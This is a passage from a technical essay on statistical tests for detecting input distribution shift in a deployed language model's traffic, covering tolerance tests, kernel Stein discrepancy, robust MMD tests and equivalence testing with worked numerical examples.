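4. When the next input arrives, multiply the score by the factor for its category, and return to step 1.

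Whatever the estimate, the factors average at most 1 under every distribution in the null, so a bad estimate delays the alarm but the false alarm guarantee still holds. In the example, once the estimate settles near 10% coding and 90% writing, the factors are about 0.18 for coding and 2 for writing. The null distribution closest to this traffic has 55% coding and 45% writing, where the average factor is 0.55 × 0.18 + 0.45 × 2, or about 1. In the actual traffic, nine writing prompts and one coding prompt multiply the score by about 93.

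If the operator had known those factors from the start, the score would have reached 20 after about seven prompts. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on how much lower the score can be when the factors must be learned. With d topics, the score after n prompts is at least the score from the best fixed set of factors divided by the binomial coefficient C(n + d − 1, d − 1). For three topics and 20 prompts, that coefficient is 231, and the alarm should come after roughly 20 prompts instead of seven. For 1,000 topics and 1,000 prompts, it is about 10⁶⁰⁰, so the bound is too weak to be useful. The method seems better suited to a short list of topics than to a long one.

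They call the result instance-optimal because the test adapts to the actual shift. Let Γ be the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to a distribution in the null, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between Q and the closest null distribution. When α is very small, the expected delay is about ln(1/α)/Γ, and to first order no valid test that always detects the shift eventually can have a shorter one. A large shift has a large Γ, so this test detects it quickly, whereas a test built for the worst case would take longer.

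Detecting shifts only just outside the ball requires a second score. At inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the procedure selects the categories whose observed share exceeds their share under P. Over the next block of inputs, the score grows if the combined share of those categories exceeds its share under P by more than ε. Averaging the two scores gives a single test that eventually detects every shift outside the ball, at close to the best possible speed in both situations.

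The test requires P to give every category a positive probability, so the operator has to assign a small probability to "new topics" even if the evaluation contained none. Its null is a total variation ball, which is larger than the Huber ball with the same ε. The false alarm guarantee therefore carries over to the Huber ball, but the test also tolerates some shifts outside it. For example, if coding rises from 50% to 60% while medical questions fall from 20% to 10%, the total variation distance is 0.10, but ε\* is 0.50 because the medical share has halved.

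### Trimming the deployment sample

Del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán (2019), in *On approximate validation of models*, test directly whether a distribution lies in the Huber ball, without a list of categories or a specified alternative. Their method applies to inputs described by a single number, such as the length of a prompt in words.

The companion paper by del Barrio and colleagues, *Box-constrained monotone L∞-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing* (2019), explains why they do not use total variation distance. Andrew Barron proved in 1989 that if P is not discrete, no test can reliably detect all distributions at a given total variation distance from it, even as the sample grows. The million-prompt list that Gretton and colleagues used against two-sample tests illustrates the difficulty. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore use a weaker distance,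 which registers fewer differences.

The method starts from an equivalent definition of the Huber ball. Q lies in the ball around P exactly when P can be recovered by trimming Q, which means removing a fraction ε of Q's probability and rescaling the rest. In the running example, removing the 10% of prompts on new topics and dividing the remaining shares by 0.9 gives back 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical questions.

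Trimming can also remove part of a prompt's weight. If the 10% contamination had consisted of extra coding prompts, deployment would have 55% coding, 27% writing and 18% medical questions. The tester cannot tell which coding prompts are extra, but lowering the weight of every coding prompt by 18% and then rescaling has the same effect as deleting the extra ones.

Suppose prompt lengths in the evaluation (P) are uniform between 0 and 1,000 words. If lengths in deployment (Q) are uniform between 0 and 1,250 words, one fifth of the prompts exceed 1,000 words. Trimming those leaves P, so Q lies in the ball at ε = 0.20. If Q is instead uniform between 0 and 800 words, no tolerance below 1 is enough, because trimming cannot create the prompts of 800 to 1,000 words that the evaluation had and deployment lacks.

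### The statistic and its error guarantees

No amount of trimming makes a finite sample match a continuous P exactly, so the test measures how close trimming can bring the sample to P. It uses the Kolmogorov distance, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does. This distance is the largest difference, over all lengths x, between the two distributions' shares of prompts no longer than x.

Each of the n deployment prompts initially has weight 1/n. A trimmed sample may give each prompt any weight between 0 and 1/[n(1 − ε)], as long as the weights add up to 1. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.10, the maximum is 1/900. The test statistic is the smallest Kolmogorov distance between P and any such weighting of the sample. An explicit formula gives the weights that minimize this distance, so a computer only has to sort the prompts by length and make a few passes through the list.

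The test rejects the tolerance null at false alarm rate α if the statistic exceeds

√[ln(2/α) / (2n)] / (1 − ε).

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.10 and α = 5%, this threshold is 0.048. The guarantee holds for any sample size and every Q in the ball, provided the inputs are independent. It follows from a standard inequality that limits how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one.

The guarantee against misses applies only to distributions some way outside the ball. With the same settings, the test misses at most 5% of the time if Q remains at a Kolmogorov distance of more than 0.095 from P even after the best trimming. For prompt length, this means that after the tester discards a tenth of the traffic, the share of prompts below some number of words must still differ from its value under P by more than 9.5 percentage points. There is no guarantee for distributions between the ball and that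 distance. This gap narrows in proportion to 1/√n, and at a fixed distance both error probabilities fall exponentially as n grows.

Del Barrio and colleagues recommend allowing 1% false alarms and 5% misses, and for those rates they list a detectable distance of 0.063 with 1,000 inputs. That figure is too low because their formula for unequal error rates omits a factor. Their own error bounds give 0.105. The mistake does not affect the false alarm thresholds or the figures for equal error rates.

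The test's power also depends on where the contamination lies. In a simulation, P was a standard normal distribution, and a tenth of the data came from either a normal distribution centred at 3 or a very narrow one centred at 0. The test separated tolerances below 10% from those above it more readily in the first case, even though the samples were smaller (2,000 to 6,000, compared with 12,500 to 50,000 in the second). Values piled up in the middle of the distribution change the cumulative shares less than values pushed out to one side.

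### Estimating the contamination level

The tester can also run the test at every tolerance and report the smallest one not rejected. This is a lower confidence limit for ε\*, so at a 5% false alarm rate it exceeds the true value in at most 5% of samples. As an estimate of ε\*, it tends to be too low and improves slowly as the sample grows. In two simulated samples of 20,000, both with a true ε\* of 0.10, it was 0.069 and 0.089.

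A second lower limit on ε\* uses the arithmetic that gave its value in the topic example. For any range of lengths J, ε\* is at least 1 − Q(J)/P(J). Del Barrio and colleagues search all ranges between observed values for the one that has lost the largest fraction of its share, and correct for the number of ranges they examine.

They applied the first method to the heights of 30,284 adults from a US health survey, taking as P a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the data. The heights of the 15,679 women and the 14,605 men each passed an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of normality, with p-values of 0.30 and 0.54, but the combined heights failed it, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The tolerance test also rejected normality for the combined heights at ε = 0.015, 0.035 and 0.055, but not at ε = 0.06. At the first three values, the trimmed distances were 0.0184, 0.0143 and 0.0110,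 against a threshold of about 0.010.

Repeating the analysis by age gave very different levels for groups that all failed the ordinary test of normality.

| Age group | Smallest tolerance not rejected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 36.7% |
| 11 to 18 | 0.6% |
| Over 18 | 6% |

A monitor could use such numbers to rank weeks or groups of users that an equality test would only flag as different. But an ε\* of 0.06 for prompts would not mean that 6% of users were doing something new. In the height example, the combined adult heights are close to a mixture of two normal distributions, one for women and one for men, in almost equal parts. The 6% measures how poorly a single normal curve fits that mixture, not the share of people with unusual heights. The mean and variance of P were also taken from the data being tested, so the stated error guarantees do not strictly apply to this example.

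For a language model, the main restriction is that each prompt must be represented by a single number. If that number is the prompt's length, the monitor cannot detect a change of subject that doesn't affect length. The formula for the best weights also requires ordering the inputs from smallest to largest, and prompts represented by hundreds of numbers have no such order. MMD and the kernel Stein discrepancy can still compare them.

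## Kernel tests with a built-in tolerance

A kernel test needs only a similarity score for each pair of inputs, so the inputs don't need to have an order. Liu and Briol published a kernel test of a tolerance null in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It works on inputs with any number of coordinates, and the operator doesn't have to specify an alternative. It is a one-sample test, so the operator needs a formula for P.

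### The kernel Stein discrepancy

The test uses the formula for P through the score s(x), which is the slope of P's log-density at x. For a standard normal distribution, the log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so s(x) = −x. Taking the slope removes the constant, so the test works even if the tester knows the density only up to a constant factor.

Charles Stein's identity links the score to the distribution. If X comes from P, then for any smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

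E[s(X) f(X) + f′(X)] = 0.

With f(x) = x and a standard normal P, the Stein identity becomes 1 − E[X²] = 0, which is true because the average of X² is 1. If deployment values have mean zero and variance 2, the expression averages −1 instead of 0, so they do not come from P. Each choice of f checks a different feature of the data. The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), written D(Q) here, is the largest violation of the identity over all functions up to a fixed size in the family defined by the kernel k.

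The tester does not have to search through these functions, because the maximum has an explicit formula:

D(Q)² = E u(Y, Y′),

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q and u is the Stein kernel,

u(x, x′) = s(x) s(x′) k(x, x′) + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′.

If each input has several coordinates, s(x) is a list of slopes, and each term becomes a sum over the coordinates. For a standard normal P and the Gaussian kernel exp[−(x − x′)²/2], the formula simplifies to

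u(x, x′) = [xx′ + 1 − 2(x − x′)²] exp[−(x − x′)²/2].

If deployment values are normal with variance 1 but mean 0.5, D(Q) is 0.38.

KSD is the MMD between Q and P under the kernel u, which is built from P's formula. For any fixed x, the average of u(x, X) over X from P is zero, so replacing k with u in the formula for MMD² removes the two terms that involve P and leaves D(Q)². The tester can therefore compute KSD without a sample from P.

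To estimate D(Q)² from n deployment inputs, the tester averages u over all n² pairs, including each input paired with itself. The test compares the square root of this average, D̂, with a threshold that comes from a bootstrap:

1. Draw n inputs from the deployment sample with replacement, and let Wᵢ be the number of times that input i comes up.
2. Compute D_W² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ − 1)(Wⱼ − 1) u(xᵢ, xⱼ).
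3. Repeat both steps many times and take as the threshold the value that D_W exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.

D_W is the distance between the resample and the original sample. It stands in for the distance between the original sample and Q, which the tester cannot observe. The ordinary KSD test of equality rejects when D̂ is above the threshold.

### How a few outliers force a rejection

An input x paired with itself contributes u(x, x) to the average. For a standard normal P and the Gaussian kernel, u(x, x) = 1 + x², which is unbounded.

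Suppose that 1,000 inputs follow P except for five copies of the value 100. Each of the 25 pairs among those copies contributes about 10,000, so together they add 0.25 to D̂², while all the other inputs add about 0.002. In a resample, the factor of 25 becomes (m − 5)², where m is the number of times the value 100 is drawn. This is at least 25 only if m is zero or at least ten, which happens in under 4% of resamples, so the test rejects at the 5% level. A larger sample would require a more extreme value, but five copies would still be enough. A script that sent one very unusual prompt five times could therefore set off a monitor's alarm.

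Liu and Briol prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs and a score that grows without limit. Under these conditions, contamination can push the probability of rejection towards one even as its share of the data shrinks to zero. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t, have a bounded score and so do not have this problem.

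The usual remedy is to tilt the kernel, which means multiplying it by a weight that declines for extreme inputs:

k(x, x′) = w(x) h(x, x′) w(x′), with w(x) = 1/√(1 + x²).

Here h is an ordinary kernel whose value depends on the distance between x and x′. The weight falls as fast as the normal score rises, so their product stays bounded. For a standard normal P and an h with bandwidth 1, the contribution of an input paired with itself becomes

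u(x, x) = 1 + 2t − t² − t³, where t = 1/(1 + x²).

| Input x | u(x, x), ordinary kernel | u(x, x), tilted kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 1.8 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 101 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 10,001 | 1.00 |

With the tilted kernel, an input at 100 has no more influence than one at zero. Theorem 3 in Liu and Briol's paper shows that, with this kernel, contamination has no effect on the rejection rate in the limit if the contaminated share falls faster than 1/√n as the sample grows. Forcing a rejection then takes on the order of √n outliers instead of five.

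The tilt does not help against a contamination fraction that stays fixed as the sample grows. Suppose 1% of inputs sit at one distant value, so that D(Q) is 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, random error in D̂ is several times larger than that, and the ten outliers barely change the rejection rate. With 100,000 inputs, the bootstrap threshold is at most 0.008, and the test rejects almost every time. Tilting works well for estimating a model's parameters because it limits how far outliers can move the estimate. But in a test of equality, even a small bounded effect eventually exceeds the threshold, which is Berkson's objection again.

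### Subtracting the tolerance

Liu and Briol therefore change the null hypothesis to D(Q) ≤ θ, where the radius θ is the largest discrepancy that the operator will accept. They keep the tilted kernel and the bootstrap, and reject when

max(0, D̂ − θ) > q,

where q is the bootstrap threshold.

The triangle inequality justifies the test, and it applies because KSD is an MMD and therefore a distance. The distance from the sample to P is at most the distance from the sample to Q plus the distance from Q to P. Under the null, the distance from Q to P is at most θ, so D̂ − θ is at most the distance from the sample to Q. The bootstrap estimates the upper 5% point of that distance. The argument works for every Q within the radius, so the test doesn't require finding a least favourable distribution.

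Theorem 4 guarantees that, as the sample grows, the false alarm rate is at most α in the limit when D(Q) ≤ θ, and the probability of an alarm tends to one when D(Q) > θ. Both guarantees are asymptotic because the bootstrap only approximates the distribution of the sampling error, so the false alarm rate at a given sample size could be somewhat above 5%.

Liu and Briol also describe a version that is valid at every sample size. It replaces the bootstrap with an inequality that bounds the sampling error for any Q. If τ∞ is the largest value of u(x, x), a standard bound of this kind is

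√(τ∞/n) × [1 + √(2 ln(1/α))].

In the normal example with 1,000 inputs, this is 0.139, while the bootstrap threshold is at most about 0.079. An operator who wants the exact guarantee therefore gets a much less sensitive test.

Even the bootstrap version is conservative. The triangle inequality covers the worst case, in which the sampling error points directly away from P, but most of the error points in other directions. If there is just enough contamination at one distant value to make D(Q) equal to θ = 0.05, D̂ typically fluctuates by about 0.22/√n, while the threshold q is at least about 1/√n. In a large sample the test would then almost never raise an alarm, although its nominal rate is 5%. This reduces its power against shifts just outside the radius.

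### From a contamination fraction to a radius

A discrepancy of 0.06 has no obvious meaning, so the operator needs a way to derive θ from something more familiar. Liu and Briol derive it from the largest contamination fraction that the operator will accept, ε₀. If Q = (1 − ε′)P + ε′R, the part that comes from P contributes nothing to the discrepancy, and

D(Q) = ε′ D(R).

D(R)² is an average of u over pairs of inputs from R, and no such average can exceed τ∞. Every distribution in the Huber ball with tolerance ε₀ therefore satisfies D(Q) ≤ θ if

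θ = ε₀ √τ∞.

For the standard normal example, u(x, x) is largest where its derivative with respect to t, 2 − 2t − 3t², is zero. This gives t = 0.549, or x = ±0.91. Then τ∞ = 1.63 and √τ∞ = 1.28, so for ε₀ = 0.05 the radius is 0.05 × 1.28 = 0.064.

The rule makes the radius large enough to contain the whole Huber ball, but other distributions also fall within it. Contamination at x = 0.91 reaches the radius at exactly 5%. At a distant value, where u(x, x) is close to 1, contamination reaches it only at 6.4%. With 10,000 inputs, the bootstrap threshold is at most 0.025, so the test would almost always detect 10% contamination at a distant value and almost never raise an alarm at 6%. A small shift of the whole normal distribution also stays within the radius, although no Huber ball with a tolerance below 1 contains it.

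The bandwidth of h affects how much extra shift the test tolerates. With a bandwidth of 0.5 instead of 1, inputs near zero become the most influential, τ∞ rises to 4, and θ rises to 0.10. The test then cannot detect distant contamination of 10% or less, even with unlimited data. With a bandwidth of 2, this threshold is 5.6%.

The choice matters more when inputs have many coordinates. For a standard normal P in d dimensions and a bandwidth λ, the calculation becomes

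u(x, x) = 1 + t − t² − t³ + td/λ², where t = 1/(1 + ‖x‖²).

In 50 dimensions with λ = 1, the maximum is 50, at the origin, and θ is 0.35. The test would then tolerate up to 35% contamination at one distant point, although the operator asked for 5%. The value at the origin determines this radius, even though a 50-dimensional normal distribution produces almost no inputs near the origin. With λ = √50, the last term is again t, and both τ∞ and θ return to their one-dimensional values.

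For most models, the operator has to estimate τ∞ because it cannot be worked out by hand. If the estimate is too low, θ is too small and the false alarm guarantee no longer covers the whole Huber ball.

### Heavy tails, intractable models and mixtures

Liu and Briol ran the test on normal data with outliers, heavy-tailed data, a model with an intractable density and measurements of galaxies. The heavy-tailed case shows how much power the test can lose when it uses the worst-case radius. Student's t distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, decreases. When Liu and Briol set the tolerance at ν₀ = 5, the test had no power.

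A likely reason is that the radius allows for contamination concentrated at the most influential point, while heavy tails spread the extra values widely on both sides. If contamination is divided equally among m distant values that are far from one another, D(Q) is only about ε′/√m. With θ = 0.064, the test cannot detect contamination spread equally over ten such values until the total exceeds 20%, which an operator who chose ε₀ = 0.05 might not expect.

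KSD is most useful when P has a formula but sampling from it is slow. Liu and Briol's example is a 50-dimensional Boltzmann machine, a model that links observed variables to binary hidden ones. The constant that makes its density integrate to one takes too long to compute, but the score does not depend on it. The test took 0.84 seconds, while drawing the model samples needed for a two-sample test took 58.40 seconds. A language model's operator gains little from this, since the evaluation suite already supplies a sample from P.

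A more serious weakness for a monitor, which Liu and Briol acknowledge, is that KSD can miss changes in the proportions of a mixture. Suppose that P is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5, and that in deployment every input comes from the one centred at −5. Half of P has disappeared, so the total variation distance is 0.50 and ε\* is practically 1. Yet D(Q) is less than 0.00001, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic sample.

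The explanation is that KSD depends on Q and P only through the difference between their scores. If Q has a smooth density with score s_Q, then

D(Q)² = E[(s(Y) − s_Q(Y)) k(Y, Y′) (s(Y′) − s_Q(Y′))].

Near −5, P's density is half that of the normal distribution centred there. Halving a density subtracts a constant from its logarithm and leaves the slope unchanged, so the scores of P and Q agree almost exactly wherever Q produces inputs. They differ only in the gap between the two clusters and beyond it, where Q has almost no probability. The ordinary KSD test has the same weakness, so the tolerance does not cause it.

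If coding and medical prompts form two well-separated clusters, a KSD monitor could miss a complete change in their shares. Such a change could easily alter the failure rate, as swapping the shares did in the earlier example. The problem is less severe when the clusters overlap, because the score in the region between them then depends on the proportions and Q produces some inputs there. MMD with an ordinary kernel does not have this problem. For the two normal distributions above, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 gives an MMD of 0.54 between P and Q.

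### A permutation test that allows for corrupted inputs

*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2025) adds a tolerance to the two-sample permutation test. The null hypothesis is that both samples came from the same distribution before someone replaced up to r of the inputs with arbitrary values. That person may look at the data first, which Huber's model does not allow.

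The correction depends on how far one replacement can move the MMD. If the kernel takes values between 0 and K, and both samples contain n inputs, replacing one input changes the MMD by at most √(2K)/n. Replacing r inputs therefore changes it by at most ε₀√(2K), where ε₀ = r/n. The corruption can raise the observed MMD by that amount. It can also lower the MMD of every shuffled division of the data by the same amount, and hence lower the permutation threshold. Schrab and Kim allow for both effects and reject when

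MMD > permutation threshold + 2ε₀√(2K).

Whenever the test statistic on the corrupted data exceeds this higher threshold, the statistic on the clean data would have exceeded the ordinary one. If the two distributions are equal, clean data exceed the ordinary threshold at most 5% of the time, so the false alarm guarantee holds at every sample size. The guarantee requires no formula for P and no bootstrap approximation.

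The correction is large in practice. It is 0.141 for K = 1 and ε₀ = 0.05, while the MMD with the same-topic kernel is only 0.117 in the running example with 10% new topics. With a 5% tolerance, the test would not raise an alarm on this traffic however much data arrived, although its contamination is twice the tolerance. The operator would have to lower ε₀ to about 0.04 for the test to detect the shift.

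Converting a Huber tolerance into a number of corrupted inputs makes the test slightly more conservative still. If each of 1,000 deployment inputs has a 5% chance of being contaminated, more than 50 will be contaminated nearly half the time. Setting r = 67 keeps the chance of more than r contaminated inputs below 1%, but raises the correction to 0.19.

Samples of different sizes create another difficulty, because a shuffle can move a corrupted input from the larger sample to the smaller one, where it carries more weight. The correction therefore becomes 2r√(2K) divided by the size of the smaller sample. If an operator has 1,000 evaluation prompts and 100,000 deployment prompts, and allows for 5% of the deployment prompts being corrupted, the correction is about 14, but the MMD cannot exceed 1.41. The operator would do better to test a random sample of 1,000 deployment prompts, so the size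 of the evaluation suite limits how much deployment data this test can use.

Schrab and Kim prove that the test detects any fixed difference as the sample grows, provided that the corruption is small enough. They also prove that it is minimax optimal, which means that no other test can guarantee detecting differences whose MMD is of smaller order than 1/√n or ε₀, whichever is larger. This result ignores constant factors, so another test might have a smaller constant than the 2√(2K) in the correction.

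Schrab and Kim also compare their test with differentially private tests, which limit how much any one person's data can influence the result. This also limits the influence of a corrupted input, so a tester can adapt private tests to this problem. In their experiments, the private tests had much lower power than their own test. Private tests add random noise to hide each person's contribution, and a monitor that only has to resist corruption does not need that noise.

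### Balls centred on samples

*Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Sun and Zou, 2022) stays closer to Huber's original problem of choosing between two hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a training sample and includes every distribution within a stated MMD of that sample. The samples can be files of prompts with no wording in common, because the kernel measures how similar the prompts are and does not require exact matches.

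One of Sun and Zou's tests limits the worst-case false alarm rate and then tries to minimise the worst-case probability of a miss. Its statistic is the smallest MMD between the new data and any distribution in the null ball. This equals the MMD to the centre minus the radius, or zero if the data fall inside the ball, so it has the same form as Liu and Briol's statistic. They prove that the test is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the probability of a miss falls exponentially at the fastest possible rate.

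A threshold that controls false alarms for every distribution in the ball can be much higher than a particular distribution requires. With K = 1 and 1,000 inputs, one standard inequality gives a threshold of about 0.09. But if the inputs come from a standard normal distribution and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1, the MMD between the sample and the distribution exceeds 0.04 less than 5% of the time.

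The centre of the ball is also a source of error in monitoring, because the operator wants to tolerate distributions near P but the ball is centred on the evaluation sample. A radius of ε₀√(2K), or 0.071 for ε₀ = 0.05, would cover the Huber ball if the centre were exactly P. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the centre could easily be 0.03 or 0.04 away from P, and the radius would have to grow by that amount to keep the guarantee.

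### What each test requires and lets through

The last column of the next table gives the smallest contamination that each test could detect with unlimited data if the operator set ε₀ = 0.05. In these calculations, P is a standard normal distribution, all the contamination is at one distant value, and the kernels have bandwidth 1. For Sun and Zou's test, the ball is centred on P with a radius of 0.071.

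| Test | Knowledge of P | False alarm guarantee | Detectable contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Briol, bootstrap version | Formula for the score | In large samples | 6.4% |
| Schrab and Kim | Sample | At every sample size | 11.3% |
| Sun and Zou | Sample, used as the centre of the ball | For every distribution in the ball | 5.6% |

These percentages would change with another kernel or kind of contamination, and they cannot be used to rank the tests at realistic sample sizes. They do show that an operator cannot treat ε₀ as the contamination level at which alarms begin. Each test is guaranteed to raise few false alarms below 5% contamination, but it also tolerates some contamination above that level. All three tests use a batch of fixed size, so their false alarm guarantees do not cover repeated testing.

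Schrab and Kim's test is the easiest to apply directly to a file of evaluation prompts. Liu and Briol's test first requires the operator to turn the prompts into numbers and fit a density to them. Any error in the fitted density counts as part of the shift, so a poor fit could use up the tolerance before deployment traffic changes.

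## Requiring proof that the shift is small

A tolerance test may raise no alarm because it had too little data. For example, the test on 1,000 inputs usually missed the rise in medical questions from 10% to 12%. A developer could also get fewer alarms by sampling less traffic.

Researchers often take the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing has changed. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a test that had only failed to find a difference.

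Equivalence testing reverses the null hypothesis. The tester assumes that the shift is at least as large as a stated margin and gives clearance only if the data contradict this. The 5% ceiling then applies to false clearances, and the tester withholds clearance when there is too little data.

### The two one-sided tests

Drug regulators have used this approach for decades. The maker of a generic drug must show that patients absorb about as much of it as of the original. Under the usual criterion, described in the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average absorption must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits reflect a clinical judgment that products outside them should not reach the market. The agency issued the final *Statistical Approaches to Establishing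 Bioequivalence* (2026) in May 2026.

The criterion combines two tests, each at the 5% level. One has the null hypothesis that the ratio is 80% or less, and the other that it is 125% or more. The maker must reject both. Running two tests requires no correction, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true, and a false clearance requires rejecting that one. The interval is at the 90% level because it leaves out 5% on each side.

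A monitor could apply the same procedure to the share of medical questions, with limits of 9% and 11%. The next table gives the approximate chance of clearance.

| Deployment inputs | True share 10% | True share 10.5% | True share 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 5% |

With 1,000 inputs, the 90% interval is about three percentage points wide and cannot fit between limits two points apart, so the operator cannot clear the share even if nothing has changed. With 100,000 inputs, the operator can almost always clear a share of 10.5%, although an equality test would also almost always reject equality. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a large sample can show both that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter.

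### Kernel equivalence tests

The two one-sided tests compare single numbers, such as averages or shares. Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between Q and P is at least a margin θ. They measure the distance with KSD if the tester has a formula for P, and with MMD if the tester has only a sample. For each distance, they give one version based on a normal approximation and one based on the bootstrap.

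The normal version for KSD gives clearance when

√n (D̂² − θ²) / σ̂ < −1.645,

where D̂ is the estimated distance and σ̂ estimates the standard deviation of √n D̂². In large samples, D̂² is approximately normal as long as Q differs from P. But when Q equals P, the normal approximation breaks down. D̂² then shrinks as 1/n instead of fluctuating on the scale of 1/√n, and its distribution is a skewed sum of chi-square variables. If the margin is small, distributions at the margin are so close to P that the normal approximation is already poor there. The usual estimate σ̂ can also be too low. Together, these errors can lead to false clearances in more than 5% of cases.

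The bootstrap version avoids the normal approximation. It uses the same threshold q as Liu and Briol's tolerance test and gives clearance when

θ − D̂ > q.

The triangle inequality justifies this rule, as it did the tolerance test. If the true distance is at least θ, D̂ can fall below θ − q only when the sampling error exceeds q, which happens at most about 5% of the time in large samples.

In the MMD version, the evaluation data are also a sample, so the tester applies the triangle inequality twice. The threshold is the upper 5% point of the sum of the two samples' sampling errors. The tester resamples each sample separately and adds the results.

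Liu and Gandy compared the versions in simulations with 100 repetitions per setting. In the simplest, the data came from a standard normal distribution and P was a normal distribution with a different mean. They set the margin to the KSD produced by a difference in means of 0.3. When the true distance equalled the margin, the normal version gave too many false clearances, while the bootstrap version stayed within the 5% limit. With 200 inputs and margins corresponding to differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the normal version's excess of false clearances was greatest at small margins. The normal version had more power throughout, but this advantage is doubtful because the test exceeds its error limit.

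They found the same problem with images of handwritten digits, where P was all ones and Q was a mixture of ones and threes. The normal MMD test again gave too many false clearances, which they attribute to the high dimension of the data (784 pixel values per image). The bootstrap test kept false clearances within its limit and almost always gave clearance when Q contained no threes. With 100 repetitions, an observed error rate near 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these experiments can reveal large failures but not small ones.

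### One interval for both decisions

The tolerance test raises an alarm when D̂ − q is above θ, and the equivalence test gives clearance when D̂ + q is below θ. An operator can therefore run both tests by checking whether the interval from D̂ − q to D̂ + q lies entirely above θ (alarm) or entirely below it (clearance). If the interval contains θ, the data are inconclusive. In large samples the interval contains the true distance at least 95% of the time, because the same sampling error limits how far D̂ can be from it in either direction.

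The earlier KSD example had a standard normal P, a tilted kernel and a radius of θ = 0.064, derived from a contamination tolerance of 5%. Suppose that 3% of deployment inputs sit at one distant value, so the true distance is 0.03. With 1,000 inputs, D̂ is typically about 0.048. It tends to be too high because the average includes each input paired with itself. The bootstrap threshold is about 0.063, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.111. Because the data are compatible with distances both below and above 0.064, the tolerance test raises no alarm and the equivalence test does not give clearance.

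The next table shows typical intervals for this and two larger shifts as the sample grows.

| Inputs | 3% contamination | 6% contamination | 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.111 (undecided) | 0.007 to 0.134 (undecided) | 0.043 to 0.170 (undecided) |
| 10,000 | 0.012 to 0.052 (clearance) | 0.041 to 0.081 (undecided) | 0.081 to 0.121 (alarm) |
| 100,000 | 0.024 to 0.037 (clearance) | 0.054 to 0.066 (undecided) | 0.094 to 0.106 (alarm) |

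With 1,000 inputs, the tolerance test treats all three shifts as acceptable, while the equivalence test treats all three as unproven. With more data, the tests can distinguish the 3% shift from the 10% shift, and they agree on both. Because the 6% shift is just inside the radius, the operator would need more than 250,000 inputs to show that it is within the radius.

The objection to the tolerance test is therefore to treating the absence of an alarm as clearance. Raising an alarm and giving clearance are separate decisions, and errors in them have different consequences. An operator has reason to require evidence that the shift is large before taking a working service offline, and evidence that it is small before relying on an old evaluation to let the model handle medical records. The error limits can also differ, for example 5% for false alarms and 1% for false clearances, with a separate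 threshold for each end of the interval.

An operator who suspended the service whenever clearance was missing would have to suspend it even when nothing had changed. With 1,000 inputs in this example, clearance requires D̂ to be below about 0.001, but D̂ is typically about 0.037 even when Q equals P. The undecided result therefore needs its own response, such as collecting more traffic or grading a sample of replies.

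Some studies of language models already report undecided results separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set a band of ±0.4 standard deviations in advance. One interval, from −0.334 to 0.139, fell inside the band, supporting the conclusion that any effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Another comparison had its own limit, and its interval was too wide to show either an effect or its absence.

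### Choosing the margin

Liu and Gandy offer a way to derive the margin from the data. The tester chooses a distance θ′ at which clearance should be likely, and a desired power, such as 80%. The margin is then

θ = θ′ + q₀.₉₅ + q₀.₈₀,

where q₀.₉₅ and q₀.₈₀ are the values that the sampling error stays below 95% and 80% of the time. In their experiments with θ′ = 0, the KSD test reached the intended 80% power when Q equalled P. The MMD test's power was close to 100%, which means that its margin was larger than necessary.

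But this margin depends on the sample size. In the normal example with θ′ = 0, it is about 0.11 with 1,000 inputs and 0.011 with 100,000. The first margin would allow clearance with 10% contamination at a distant value, while the second would rule out clearance even with 3%. As the sample grows, any fixed shift eventually becomes too large to clear, which is Berkson's objection in another form. Lakens proposes a similar margin for psychologists who have no better basis for one. With 100 people per group, for instance, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is 0.414 standard deviations. Such a margin reflects what a study of a given size can establish, not how much change is safe, so it is a poor basis for clearing a deployed model.

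Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend replacing the fixed margin with a reported upper confidence limit on the distance, such as "below 0.052" for the 3% shift with 10,000 inputs. If a decision's loss never decreases as the distance grows, then with the stated confidence the actual loss is no greater than the loss at that limit. They argue that a fixed margin is enough only if the loss depends solely on which side of the margin the true distance lies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, already takes this approach. With more than 11,000 paired trials, it reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of a verdict at a chosen margin.

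Critics answer that a margin taken from the data is only exploratory, since an identical repeat of the study would confirm it about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the limit should be judged by how useful it is to a decision maker. That reply is convincing for a report that someone will read, but an automatic system still needs a cutoff. The condition on the loss is also hard to meet in monitoring, because two shifts at the same distance from P can differ greatly in the harm they do. Only the worst loss within a given distance is sure not to decrease as the distance grows.

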